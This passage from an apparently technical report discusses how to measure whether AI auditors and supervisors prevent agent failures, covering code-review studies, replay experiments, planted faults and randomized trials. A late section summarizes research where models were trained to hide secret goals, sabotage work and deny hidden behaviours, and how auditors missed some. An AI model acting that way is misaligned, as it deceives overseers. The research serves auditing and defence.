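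A short formula gives the precision that an auditor needs. Let $\pi$ be its precision, $q$ the chance that the worker repairs a real mistake, and $b$ the chance that it breaks correct work after a false alarm. Each finding then removes $\pi q$ failures on average and adds $(1-\pi)b$. The loop leaves fewer failures only if

$$\pi q > (1-\pi)\,b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi > \frac{b}{q+b}.$$

The threshold is about 4% for the two workers that stayed in one conversation, just below Auditor B's precision of 5%. For the two that started a new conversation, it is 24% to 26%, just below Auditor A's precision of 27%.

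The figures for new conversations are less certain. They combine two experiments, one in which the simulated auditor rejected 10% of correct work and one in which it rejected 50%. In the 10% experiment alone, Opus 5.5 broke correct work after 9.5% of 169 false alarms. That rate would raise Opus 5.5's threshold to 36%, and Auditor A would then do net harm. The formula also leaves out any damage the worker does while repairing a real mistake.

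Even a harmless false alarm takes work. In the same conversation, GPT-6 Astra used a median of 6 model calls per false alarm and GPT-5.6 used 8, so Auditor A's 95 false alarms would take roughly 570 to 760 calls.

### How developers respond to AI reviewers

Most evidence from everyday use concerns AI reviewers that comment on code written by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. An AI reviewer started 155,397 of them, but only 928 of those concerned code written by an agent, and in 94% of the 928 the agent was reviewing its own code. These data therefore mostly describe human developers, who can dismiss a bad comment more easily than the workers in BOBA-Bench did.

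Estimates of how often developers act on AI comments vary widely, largely because researchers count different things.

| Study | What it counts | AI reviewer | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments whose thread someone marked as resolved | 55% to 73% | not reported |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code changes that developers adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |

Cynthia and colleagues studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. People marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's threads as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's, and 54.8% of Codex's. A developer can do this with one click and without changing any code, so these figures probably overstate how often the code was fixed. The paper dates the latest pull requests to December 2023, which is presumably an error because GitHub introduced Copilot's reviewer more than a year later.

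The marking is also wrong in the other direction, because developers sometimes accept a comment and leave its thread open. This happened in 114 of the 470 exchanges, all of which come from unresolved threads with a developer reply. In 112 others, the developer explained that the code was intentional. In 67, the comment was wrong, and in another 12 the reviewer had missed an existing fix. The share of all AI comments that were wrong is unknown, because 93% of the unresolved comments received no reply.

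Zhong and colleagues report the adoption rate, which is a stricter measure because it counts only suggestions that end up in the code. Developers adopted human suggestions more than three times as often as AI suggestions. The code also grew more in size and complexity after they adopted an AI suggestion than after they adopted a human one. The AI reviewers may have proposed different kinds of changes, such as extra error handling, but unnecessary edits could also explain the growth.

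*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 22,000 comments from 16 older AI review tools. Comments led to changes more often when they were short, contained code, and came from a review that a developer had requested. The effect of the request may reflect the developer more than the tool, since people who ask for a review are probably readier to act on it.

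### Why an accepted comment may prevent nothing

When a developer accepts a comment, that is evidence they found it convincing or easy to satisfy. The comment prevented a failure only if it concerned a fault that would have affected someone, the edit removed that fault, and nobody else would have caught it in time.

Many accepted comments don't meet the first condition. Cynthia and colleagues found that 41.6% of Copilot's resolved comments suggested a different approach or concerned documentation, while 18.1% concerned missing or incorrect functions. Better documentation can be useful, but it doesn't make a failed task succeed. For Cursor and Codex, about 88% of resolved comments concerned missing or incorrect functions, so their resolved comments are more likely to be about real failures. Copilot's higher resolution rate therefore doesn't prove that it prevents more failures.

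Merge rates are an even less direct measure of the outcome that matters. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests written by coding agents. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The paper concludes that automated reviewers can't replace people. But people tend to comment on pull requests they care about, which would have been more likely to be merged anyway. A reviewer that correctly exposed bad code would also lower the merge rate.

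Chowdhury and colleagues also searched the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for keywords about serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained any of these keywords. They conclude that poor comments contributed to the abandonment, but they didn't analyse the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as poor.

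Vendors' figures are even harder to interpret. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was switched on, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. That could mean the AI had found everything important, or that people had stopped checking the code.

### More activity around the reviewer

An auditor can also change how much work people submit. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used GitHub's introduction of Copilot Reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment. After a project adopted it, pull requests increased sharply, and so did reviewing by the project's maintainers, the people who decide what to merge. Over time, people submitted less, but the increase in pull requests from automated accounts persisted. Reviews of human contributions became faster,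 while automated contributions took longer to merge.

Most of those automated accounts followed fixed rules to do tasks such as updating a software library, and accounts the researchers classed as agents submitted only 1.7% of all pull requests. The result still shows why faster reviews don't guarantee less work, since maintainers end up busier if the number of submissions grows enough to outweigh the time saved on each review.

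Findings without proof can overwhelm the people who have to check them. Xu and colleagues cite the case of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. The project used to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, but it ended the payments in January 2026 after a surge of low-quality, AI-generated reports that took up a lot of the maintainers' time and revealed few real problems.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that automated comments inflate a project's apparent review effort unless someone counts them separately from human comments. A project could therefore appear to review its code more thoroughly while people read less of it.

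These studies measure resolution, adoption, merging and workload, but not whether fewer defects reached users. Counting later bug fixes seems an obvious way to find out, but the count also depends on how much work developers are doing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined pull requests in a large company after it had told developers to use AI to raise their output. In the seven days after an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after their other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. After adjustment, the difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, well within chance. The extra fixes are therefore not good evidence of defective code, since developers were busier in general after their AI-written pull requests. A team that judged its auditor by the number of later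 fixes could likewise mistake a rise or fall in developers' activity for a rise or fall in defects.

A similar gap between activity and results appears in AI-assisted coding as a whole. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Their research doesn't concern auditing loops, so it can't show that auditors cause the gap.

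Companies that run their own automated reviewers tend to report volume. Meta's system, RADAR, first uses fixed rules and a model that estimates risk to select code changes that look safe. A language model then reviews them, and RADAR merges those that pass a final set of automatic checks. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) states that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000, and that its gradual rollout did not compromise safety in production.

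RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, so a low failure rate among the merged changes would not be surprising. Judging the review step would require knowing how many faulty changes it stopped and how many of its rejections people confirmed. The paper also reports that RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps changes reviewed by people took more than three times as long.

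### When criticism is worth the work

A real repair can also prevent later failures, because later work may depend on what was repaired. BOBA-Bench compared how often five models failed the next request after a repaired mistake, an unrepaired mistake, and work that had been correct from the start.

| Worker | Next request failed after a repair | After an unrepaired mistake | After correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
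| Claude Fable 5 | 5.7% | 22.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.1% | 28.2% | 4.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 12.4% | 30.0% | 16.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.5% | 31.1% | 11.9% |

After repairing a mistake, the models did about as well as if they had never made it. They may have done better than after unrepaired mistakes partly because workers probably repair the easier mistakes, which may also occur in easier projects. Even so, Auditor A's 11 to 16 repairs could prevent some further failures, while the new errors Auditor B causes would offset its two or three repairs.

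Criticism also has the most room to help when the worker often fails when working alone. With an auditor that caught every failure and raised no false alarms, GLM-5.2 got every request right in 41.4% of BOBA-Bench chains, up from 27.9%. Fable 5 rose from 65.7% to 77.5%. The gains were similar in percentage points, but GLM-5.2's score grew by about half and Fable 5's by less than a fifth. This fits Anthropic's report that its grading loop helped most on the hardest problems.

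A supervisor can also be useful without preventing any failures, by cutting wasted steps. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe one called SupervisorAgent. A simple program watches a team of agents for three signs of trouble: an explicit error, repetitive behaviour, and very long output from a tool. An agent might, for instance, scroll through a web page screen by screen when it could search for a word. Only when the program detects one of these signs does it call the supervisor, a language model that has several options:

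- It can let the agents continue, if the repetition is the sensible way to do the task.
- It can add a short hint.
- It can replace the tool's output with a shorter or corrected version.
- It can start another agent to verify a fact.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the supervisor cut the average number of tokens per question by 30%, from about 528,000 to 371,000. The success rate was 50.91% with and without it. The percentages by difficulty imply that the agents solved two fewer medium-difficulty questions and two more of the hardest ones with the supervisor, which could easily be chance.

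This is a good result for a supervisor meant to save money, but a team that counted prevented failures would see no benefit. Readers couldn't infer either outcome from the number of interventions. Lin and colleagues measured success and cost on the same questions with and without the supervisor, so readers can see which one changed.

### When to close a finding

A loop produces less busywork if it closes a finding as fixed only when three conditions hold:

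1. **A reproduced fault.** The auditor supplies a state check that fails on the current work because of the reported fault.
2. **A change.** The worker changes the work to remove the fault.
3. **A passing check.** The same check passes after the change, and the checks that passed before still do.

If the auditor can't reproduce the fault, the system records the finding as unproven and doesn't send it to the worker as an instruction. Suggestions about style go on a separate list. The dashboard counts a finding as a fix only if it meets all three conditions.

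To show that a repair worked, a test has to fail before the change and pass after it. This is easy to forget when the tests pass. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with coding agents and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example of how a weaker rule fails. A function that reads a quantity should reject zero and every negative number, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The code then goes through four revisions:

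1. Someone reformats the line, which changes nothing about its behaviour.
2. A new condition rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
3. A helper function takes over the check and handles every case correctly.
4. A later edit to the helper lets zero through again.

A system that closes the finding when the commented line changes would close it at the first revision. A system that tests only −3 would close it at the second. A system that tests both −3 and 0 but stops testing once both pass would close it correctly at the third but miss the fault's return at the fourth.

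Alenezi constructed 441 such findings in small Python programs and used a larger set of hidden checks to test whether the fault was present after each revision.

| When the system treats the fault as fixed | Faults still present but treated as fixed | Returned faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The commented lines have changed | 73% | 5% |
| The reviewer's example has passed once | 48% | 0% |
| The reviewer's example passes, with rechecks | 37% | 45% |
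| Three checks have passed once | 30% | 0% |
| Three checks pass, with rechecks | 11% | 80% |

With five checks instead of three, the share of remaining faults that the system treated as fixed fell to 3%, and it detected 97% of returned faults. These rates depend on how Alenezi built the examples. For instance, many of the revisions were cosmetic, which makes the rule about changed lines look especially bad. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the differences, and it favours running several checks and repeating them later.

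The checks in the table came from the same set as the hidden checks, and a real auditor wouldn't have that set. Alenezi therefore also had an AI agent write three checks for each type of fault, using only the review comment and the original code. These checks treated 13% of the remaining faults as fixed and detected 88% of the faults that returned, so a comment can contain enough information to write a useful check.

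Alenezi's method avoids rerunning every check after every edit. It records which parts of the program a check used and reruns the check only when one of those parts changes. In all 6,420 comparisons, it gave the same verdict as rerunning every check, and it ran 34% fewer checks. It was still about three times slower, because each check took only microseconds and the record-keeping took longer than the skipped checks would have. Alenezi estimates that the method saves time once a check takes more than about 0.4 milliseconds, as most real tests do.

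The rule doesn't protect against a check that requires the wrong result. Such a check fails correct work, and the worker can pass it by introducing a fault. This happened when a faulty program led a worker to move two issues to the wrong team. The expected result therefore has to come from the task or the user, though people and models can still read a request differently. Alenezi had a second AI agent write its own definition of a complete fix for each type of fault. The agent's verdicts differed from those of the original hidden checks in 7% of cases, mostly because the comment left the intended behaviour unclear, such as whether a valid e-mail domain may end in a dot.

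The rule also has a drawback, because an auditor may be right about a fault but unable to demonstrate it. The BOBA-Bench reviewers seldom wrote tests that could distinguish a wrong version from a correct one, so many of their correct rejections would remain unproven. A person can review the unproven findings on the most important work, where missing a real fault would be worse than spending time on false alarms.

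## Measuring the failures an auditor prevents

An auditor can find a real fault and get it repaired without preventing a failure, because the worker might have noticed the fault itself a few steps later. Counting prevented failures requires knowing how the same task would have ended without the auditor. In everyday use each run happens only once, but in a simulated environment researchers can rewind a run and replay it. Canale and Soulis do this in *ReplayRCA*, using the paired placebo to represent the outcome without an auditor.

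### Rewinding a run

The environment is deterministic, so the system can return to an earlier step by replaying the recorded actions from the beginning. During the replay, it checks that every reply matches the recorded one byte for byte. After the corrected action, the worker continues alone until it declares the task complete or runs out of steps.

Canale and Soulis run five continuations after the correction and five after the worker's original action, which serves as the placebo. Their score, causal repair, is the first group's success rate minus the second's, in percentage points. The placebo needs fresh continuations because the researchers selected the recorded run for having failed, which makes it a biased comparison. The same worker might succeed from the same point on another try.

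Subtracting the placebo can change which auditor looks better. After corrections by DeepSeek V4 Pro, 53.2% of continuations succeeded, compared with 45.5% after corrections by Claude Opus 5.5. But DeepSeek tended to choose steps from which the worker recovered more often anyway. With the placebo subtracted, DeepSeek scored 42.3 points and Claude scored 42.9.

For the 13 models tested, the subtraction removed between 2 and 12 points, much less than the 27.7% success rate after restarts at a random step. This is probably because the models usually chose the step where the mistake happened. Replaying the original action there repeats the mistake, while a restart at an earlier, harmless step gives the worker a chance to avoid it.

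The auditor can't send the worker advice. The system discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action, so a correction can help only through the action itself, such as opening a document or issuing the right refund. The results therefore don't show how much written feedback would help.

### The simulated back office

The tasks come from OpsWorld, a simulation of an online retailer's back office with customers, orders, refunds, internal documents, support tickets and three warehouses. In one type of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The worker has to find the current policy rather than an outdated one, subtract earlier refunds, exclude promotional orders and apply an annual limit. It may also have to open an unremarkably titled memo that changes the promised delivery dates because of a strike. At the hardest level, some information, such as a handwritten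 delivery date, appears only in images.

A program scores each run, without a model judge, by comparing the final state with the expected one. Refunds must be right to the cent for each order, stock movements must match for each product and warehouse, and required e-mails must go to the right person with the required content. The researchers tested the program on 720 generated tasks. It accepted a reference solution to every task and rejected every run in which nothing had been done.

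The workers were four small models with their reasoning turned off. A failure qualified only if the worker failed the same task in at least two of three attempts. Canale and Soulis then replayed each run from just before its first irreversible action, without correcting anything. They kept a failed run if at most one of five continuations succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did. This left 62 failures and 41 successes out of 143 runs.

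### Diagnosis after the failure

In one part of the experiment, the 13 models audited failed runs. Each model saw the complete record of a run, was told that the run had failed, and had to choose one step and a replacement action for it. Grok 4.7 scored highest with 51.3 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest with 32.3. No difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't establish that any model is a better auditor than another.

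The size of the repair depended heavily on the kind of failure. When a run lacked a refund and a correct e-mail, the average repair was 73.5 points, probably because correcting the refund often led the worker to write the e-mail too. When the final state had three or more kinds of error, the average was 13.4 points. One action can seldom repair several independent mistakes. Five of the 62 runs were never repaired by any model.

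Earlier benchmarks usually score a diagnosis by whether it names the same step as a human or model label. Canale and Soulis cite research showing that an auditor could always name the last step and be right on 67% to 96% of cases in existing collections. In OpsWorld, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Replay also allows more than one valid repair. If a worker skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, an auditor can get credit for making the worker read the policy or for correcting the refund.

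### Supervision during the run

The other part of the experiment is closer to an auditing loop. Five supervisors watched the 62 runs heading for failure and 25 of the runs heading for success, without knowing which was which. Each run had a checkpoint before every refund, cancellation, e-mail, stock adjustment and declaration of completion, and the supervisor could replace the pending action at one of them.

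The table shows how often each supervisor intervened and what the interventions achieved. Youden's J, calculated for this report, counts a run as flagged if the supervisor intervened. The gain is the causal repair on failing runs. The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and subtracts 5 points for each intervention as a penalty for interrupting the worker.

| Supervisor | Intervened, failing runs | Intervened, succeeding runs | Youden's J | Gain on failing runs | Net score |
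|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 0.87 | 45.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 0.88 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 0.94 | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 0.68 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 0.88 | 30.6 | 18.1 |

These supervisors prevented failures. A gain of 45.5 points on 62 runs is about 28 more successes, and Sol's gain of 30.6 points is about 19. But the supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so more than half of their interventions on these runs did not lead to success.

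How well an auditor detected failures was also a poor guide to how well it prevented them. Haiku had the best J but only the third-highest gain. DeepSeek and Sol had the same recall and false-alarm rate, because they intervened in the same numbers of failing and succeeding runs, but DeepSeek's gain was 12.9 points higher.

False alarms did almost no harm here. The supervisor usually issued the refund or sent the e-mail instead of the worker, and the worker then completed the task. Interventions on runs that were succeeding changed the success rate by between 0 and 0.8 points on average. This is a milder test than BOBA-Bench, where workers were told to change their code after a false alarm.

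The net scores depend heavily on the share of runs that fail, which was 71% in this experiment. If $p$ is that share, $g$ the gain on failing runs, $r$ the share of failing runs with an intervention, $f$ the share of succeeding runs with one, and $\lambda$ the cost of an interruption, the net benefit per run is about

$$p\,g - \lambda\,\bigl(p\,r + (1-p)\,f\bigr).$$

The formula leaves out the small effect on succeeding runs. With 5% of runs failing and $\lambda$ at 5 points, Gemini's benefit falls to 1.7 points per run, DeepSeek's to 1.4, Haiku's to 1.3 and Sol's to 0.7. Luna's falls to −0.1 because it interrupted a third of the runs that were going well. The false-alarm rates behind these figures are rough because they come from only 25 succeeding runs. The 5-point penalty is also a convention, so an operator would have to substitute a value that reflects the harm an interruption does in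 its own work.

The two most effective supervisors also wrote the most text per decision, most of it probably reasoning. Gemini produced about 59,000 output tokens per run and DeepSeek about 79,000, compared with 9,000 for Sol (calls multiplied by tokens per call). The extra text may partly explain their lead, but five supervisors are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

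A flaw in the design could have made the supervisors look better than they were. Every failing run came from one of three weaker workers, while 18 of the 25 succeeding runs came from a stronger one, Qwen 3.8 Flash. A supervisor could have scored well by recognising the weaker workers' style and intervening only on their runs. To test this, Canale and Soulis had four of the five supervisors review six more successful runs by the weaker workers. Supervisors relying on style would have raised false alarms more often on the weaker workers' successes than on Qwen's. Across all five supervisors, they did so less often, in 5 of 59 reviews (8%) for the weaker workers and 16 of 90 (18%) for Qwen.

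### Why a good diagnosis came too late to help

On the same 62 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 45.2 points after the fact and 30.6 points live, a gap of 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). Gemini, Luna and Haiku also did both jobs, but none showed a reliable difference between its two scores.

The live supervisor can act only before an irreversible action, but this restriction doesn't explain the gap. Sol chose a step where the live supervisor could also have acted in 90% of its valid diagnoses, and repairs at those steps averaged 48.2 points.

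The more likely explanation is how Sol used its one intervention. On failing runs, 81% of its live interventions made the worker read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Sol also intervened earliest, and in 40% of the runs it acted before the step it later identified as the one to correct.

Suppose a worker is about to issue the first of several refunds without reading the strike memo. A supervisor replaces the refund with an instruction to open the memo. The worker reads it but applies the new dates to the wrong orders. The supervisor can see the mistake coming but can no longer stop it. After the fact, the same model would know that the run had failed and could replace the wrong refund itself.

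In the diagnoses made after the fact, corrections that made a worker read something averaged 41.1 points, close to the 46.5 for corrections that redid the faulty action. But making such a correction early leaves more decisions to a worker that has shown it can get them wrong. Sol might do better if it could intervene several times, which this experiment did not allow.

Operators should therefore test a supervisor on the job it will do. Ranking by diagnostic skill would have placed Sol well ahead of Haiku, but Haiku prevented slightly more failures when supervising live.

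### Why these supervisors did better than other auditors

A J of 0.68 to 0.94 is surprising, given that many transcript judges and code reviewers in other experiments performed close to chance. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap, but Canale and Soulis did not vary them one at a time, so these explanations remain hypotheses.

**Weaker workers.** The supervisors used high or maximum reasoning, while the workers used none. In BOBA-Bench, by contrast, strong models reviewed equally strong models' work. The difference in reasoning may matter more than the difference between models, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the worker in 41 of the 62 failing runs and also the second-best supervisor. Shared training evidently didn't stop it from correcting many of its own mistakes, which may have come more from skipping a page or a memo than from a false belief.

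The researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen, but couldn't get enough. Qwen passed 92% of 210 attempts at the late-delivery tasks. Only three tasks produced repeated failures, and Qwen succeeded in 60% to 80% of the replays of those runs, so none qualified. We therefore don't know how well the supervisors would do with a strong worker.

The selection removed 40 of 143 runs, including those where a restart alone often changed the result, so the supervisors mostly had to distinguish runs that reliably failed from runs that reliably succeeded. A deployed auditor also has to judge runs that could either succeed or fail, and it will probably have a lower J on them.

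A supervisor that can see the policy and the orders can recalculate a refund before it goes out. It can also notice when the worker has listed a document but not opened it. In 17 of the 33 failures with images, the worker had opened none of the images. A BOBA-Bench reviewer had no comparable source for calculating the right result. But access to the right information can't be the whole explanation, because Advani's judges did badly even with the list of expected actions.

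The runs had 17 checkpoints on average, and each presented the supervisor with one specific action. A transcript judge gets the whole run at once, often with a confident closing message. But more checkpoints also create more opportunities for false alarms. A supervisor that wrongly intervened at 1% of checkpoints would interrupt about 16% of sound runs with 17 checkpoints. Judging one action at a time may therefore help more than having many chances to intervene.

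The last hypothesis would be easy to test by showing the same supervisors each finished transcript once, without telling them the outcome, and asking whether the run had failed. If J fell sharply, the checkpoints would be a large part of the explanation.

All of these results come from one simulated company, and 62 failures are a small sample. The confidence intervals for the supervisors' net scores are about 15 to 17 points wide.

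### Planted faults with clean controls

An operator can't return a bank or a customer's inbox to an earlier state to replay an agent's run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) find in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that current testing frameworks offer little support for replay even on a test system, and that agent frameworks rarely let developers inject faults. Operators can still estimate an auditor's value without replay, and the quickest way is to plant known faults.

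1. The operator copies finished work that has passed a reliable state check.
2. It introduces one fault into some of the copies, such as a refund of $24.50 in place of $245, and confirms that the state check now fails.
3. It leaves the other copies unchanged as clean controls.
4. It mixes both kinds into the auditor's normal queue, without any sign that they are tests, on a system where a wrong refund can't reach a customer.
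5. It calculates recall from the faulty copies and the false-alarm rate from the clean ones.

If the auditor catches 70 of 100 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 60% to 78%. If it catches 7 of 10, the interval is roughly 40% to 90%. The test also needs runs without planted faults, because otherwise an auditor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

The operator can also use the faulty copies to measure repair. It sends the auditor's findings to the worker, lets the worker revise the work, and runs the state check again. For comparison, it asks the worker to review other faulty copies without any findings. The difference between the shares of copies repaired with and without findings is a rough substitute for the paired placebo.

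Anthropic has used planted faults to test agents that audit other models for hidden behaviour. These tests concern a model's general conduct rather than whether it completed a task, but the logic is the same because the researchers know what there is to find. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an investigator agent that examined a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The investigator could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. It identified the goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions.

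The investigator often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. Anthropic therefore ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic could measure the effect of this change because an agent can start each attempt afresh. Such a comparison is harder with human auditors, who know the answer after one attempt.

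Another agent held varied conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. Anthropic cautions that planted behaviours may differ from those that arise by accident. Anthropic also used the hidden-goal test while developing the investigator, so the investigator's result on that test may be too favourable.

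In a later test, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and kept two benign models as controls. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read the most suspicious conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

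The researchers knew which models were saboteurs, so they could see where the automated audit failed. The auditor nearly always recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of them, many of which contained other erratic behaviour. An operator with the same problem would need to change how the system summarises findings, because judging individual conversations better would not help much.

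The choice of controls also affected how easy the saboteurs were to spot. The benign models in the test misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on the automatic scores alone. Controls that are cleaner than ordinary work make an auditor look better than it is. For agents that handle refunds, the clean copies should include unusual but correct cases, such as a refund in two payments.

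How researchers plant a fault can also affect the result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained the models not to admit it. A basic investigator found the behaviour in about 37% of attempts, and the best tools raised this above 50%. Behaviours taught through invented documents were much easier to find than those taught through example conversations. An operator should therefore plant faults in several ways, preferably using faults copied from real failures.

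*AuditBench* let the investigator submit up to ten guesses and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. Nine wrong guesses alongside a right one didn't lower the score, so the success rates don't show how useful the full list would be to someone who had to act on it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which revealed the behaviour when tested alone often failed to help the investigator. It used them too rarely, followed false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Tests with planted faults should therefore run the complete audit loop, because testing a tool alone can overestimate what the auditor will achieve with it.

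### State checks on work that passed

Planted faults measure how well an auditor catches the kinds of faults someone thought to plant. To find what it misses in ordinary work, the operator can randomly sample the work the auditor has passed and run a careful state check on each item. The check can be slow or done by hand because it covers only the sample.

If a share $m$ of the passed work is faulty, a random sample of $n$ items contains no fault with probability $(1-m)^n$. After finding none, the upper 95% confidence limit for $m$ is

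$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no misses in 300 items, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one miss. If the state check detects only 80% of faults, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

In the example with 1,000 completion claims, Auditor A passes 870, of which 15 are false. Auditor B also passes 870, but 43 or 44 of those are false. A sample of 300 passed claims from each auditor would contain about 5 false claims for A and 15 for B, so it would probably reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the number of findings.

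The sample can also provide an estimate of recall. The operator checks all 130 of A's findings and confirms that 35 are real. If the sample then contains 5 misses, the estimate for all 870 passed claims is 14.5, and the estimated recall is

$$\frac{35}{35+14.5} \approx 71\%.$$

The miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only five misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 3.9%, which puts recall between 51% and 88%.

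A low miss rate may also occur because the worker made few false claims. If only 0.5% of the worker's claims were false, an auditor that passed everything would still have a 22% chance of showing no misses in a sample of 300. The sample shows how many failures remain after the audit, but not how many the auditor removed.

The operator should draw the sample after the auditor has given its verdicts, and neither the worker nor the auditor should know which items will be in the sample. The operator can check a larger share of the riskier tasks, such as large refunds, but then has to weight the results by how common each kind of task is. Otherwise, the overall miss rate will mostly reflect the riskier tasks.

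### Switching the auditor off at random

The most direct way to measure prevention in live work is to switch the auditor off for a random share of tasks. The operator assigns each task to the audited or unaudited group before the worker starts, then runs the same state check on both groups at the end. The difference between their failure rates includes the effects of repairs, damage from false alarms, and any change in the worker's behavior caused by being audited.

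Random assignment is essential because staff who could choose when to use the auditor would probably use it on the difficult tasks, making the auditor appear to cause failures. The state check also has to be separate from the auditor so that the auditor doesn't help grade its own results.

The drawback is the number of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

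$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

tasks. The table gives some examples.

| Failures without the auditor | Failures with the auditor | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | about 330 |
| 5% | 3% | about 1,500 |
| 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |
| 1% | 0.6% | about 7,800 |

With GPT-6 Astra as the worker and the repair and breakage rates from BOBA-Bench, Auditor A would reduce failures from 5% to about 3.6%. Detecting that reduction would take a large experiment, with about 3,300 tasks per group.

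The groups can differ in size. If the auditor reduces failures from 5% to 3% and the operator switches it off for only 10% of tasks, the experiment needs about 10,000 tasks, compared with 3,000 for equal groups, but only about 1,000 tasks go without an auditor instead of 1,500. This suits an operator with many tasks and a strong reason to protect most of them.

Some tasks should not run without protection. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the strength of monitoring on the stakes, whether the action can be undone, and how much freedom the agent has. Its examples of irreversible actions include transferring money and deleting records. For these, the operator can have a person approve every action in the group without the auditor. The experiment then compares the auditor with a person instead of with no protection, which may be the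 relevant comparison if the auditor is meant to replace the person.

It also helps to run the auditor in the group where it would otherwise be switched off, and store its findings without sending them to anyone. The state checks then show which findings were real and what the auditor missed. If the auditor reviewed the work while it was still in progress, they also show how often the worker corrected a fault the auditor had found without being told about it. The operator pays for findings it doesn't use, and Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

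Tasks that affect each other need a different assignment. If several agents work on the same code, an unrepaired mistake in a task without an auditor can cause a failure in a later task with one. The auditor would then seem to help less than it does. The operator can avoid this by assigning whole projects, but tasks in the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional task contributes less information. With 20 tasks per project and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the required number of tasks is

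$$1 + (20-1)\times 0.1 = 2.9$$

times as large. Detecting a reduction from 5% to 3% would then take about 4,400 tasks per group, or some 220 projects.

An operator needs another comparison group to separate the effect of the auditor's criticism from the effect of the extra work it triggers. In this group, the worker gets a neutral request to check and finish its work, with the same budget for revisions. In a small experiment by Ning and colleagues, such a request led to more correct results than their faulty checks did.

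At 50 tasks a week, an experiment with 3,000 tasks would take more than a year, and the operator would probably have replaced the worker's model by then. A small operator is better off planting 100 faults among clean controls on a copy of its system and repeating the test whenever it changes the worker or the auditor. It can also check a sample of the work the auditor passed, and randomly switch off the auditor only for the kinds of task it handles in large numbers.
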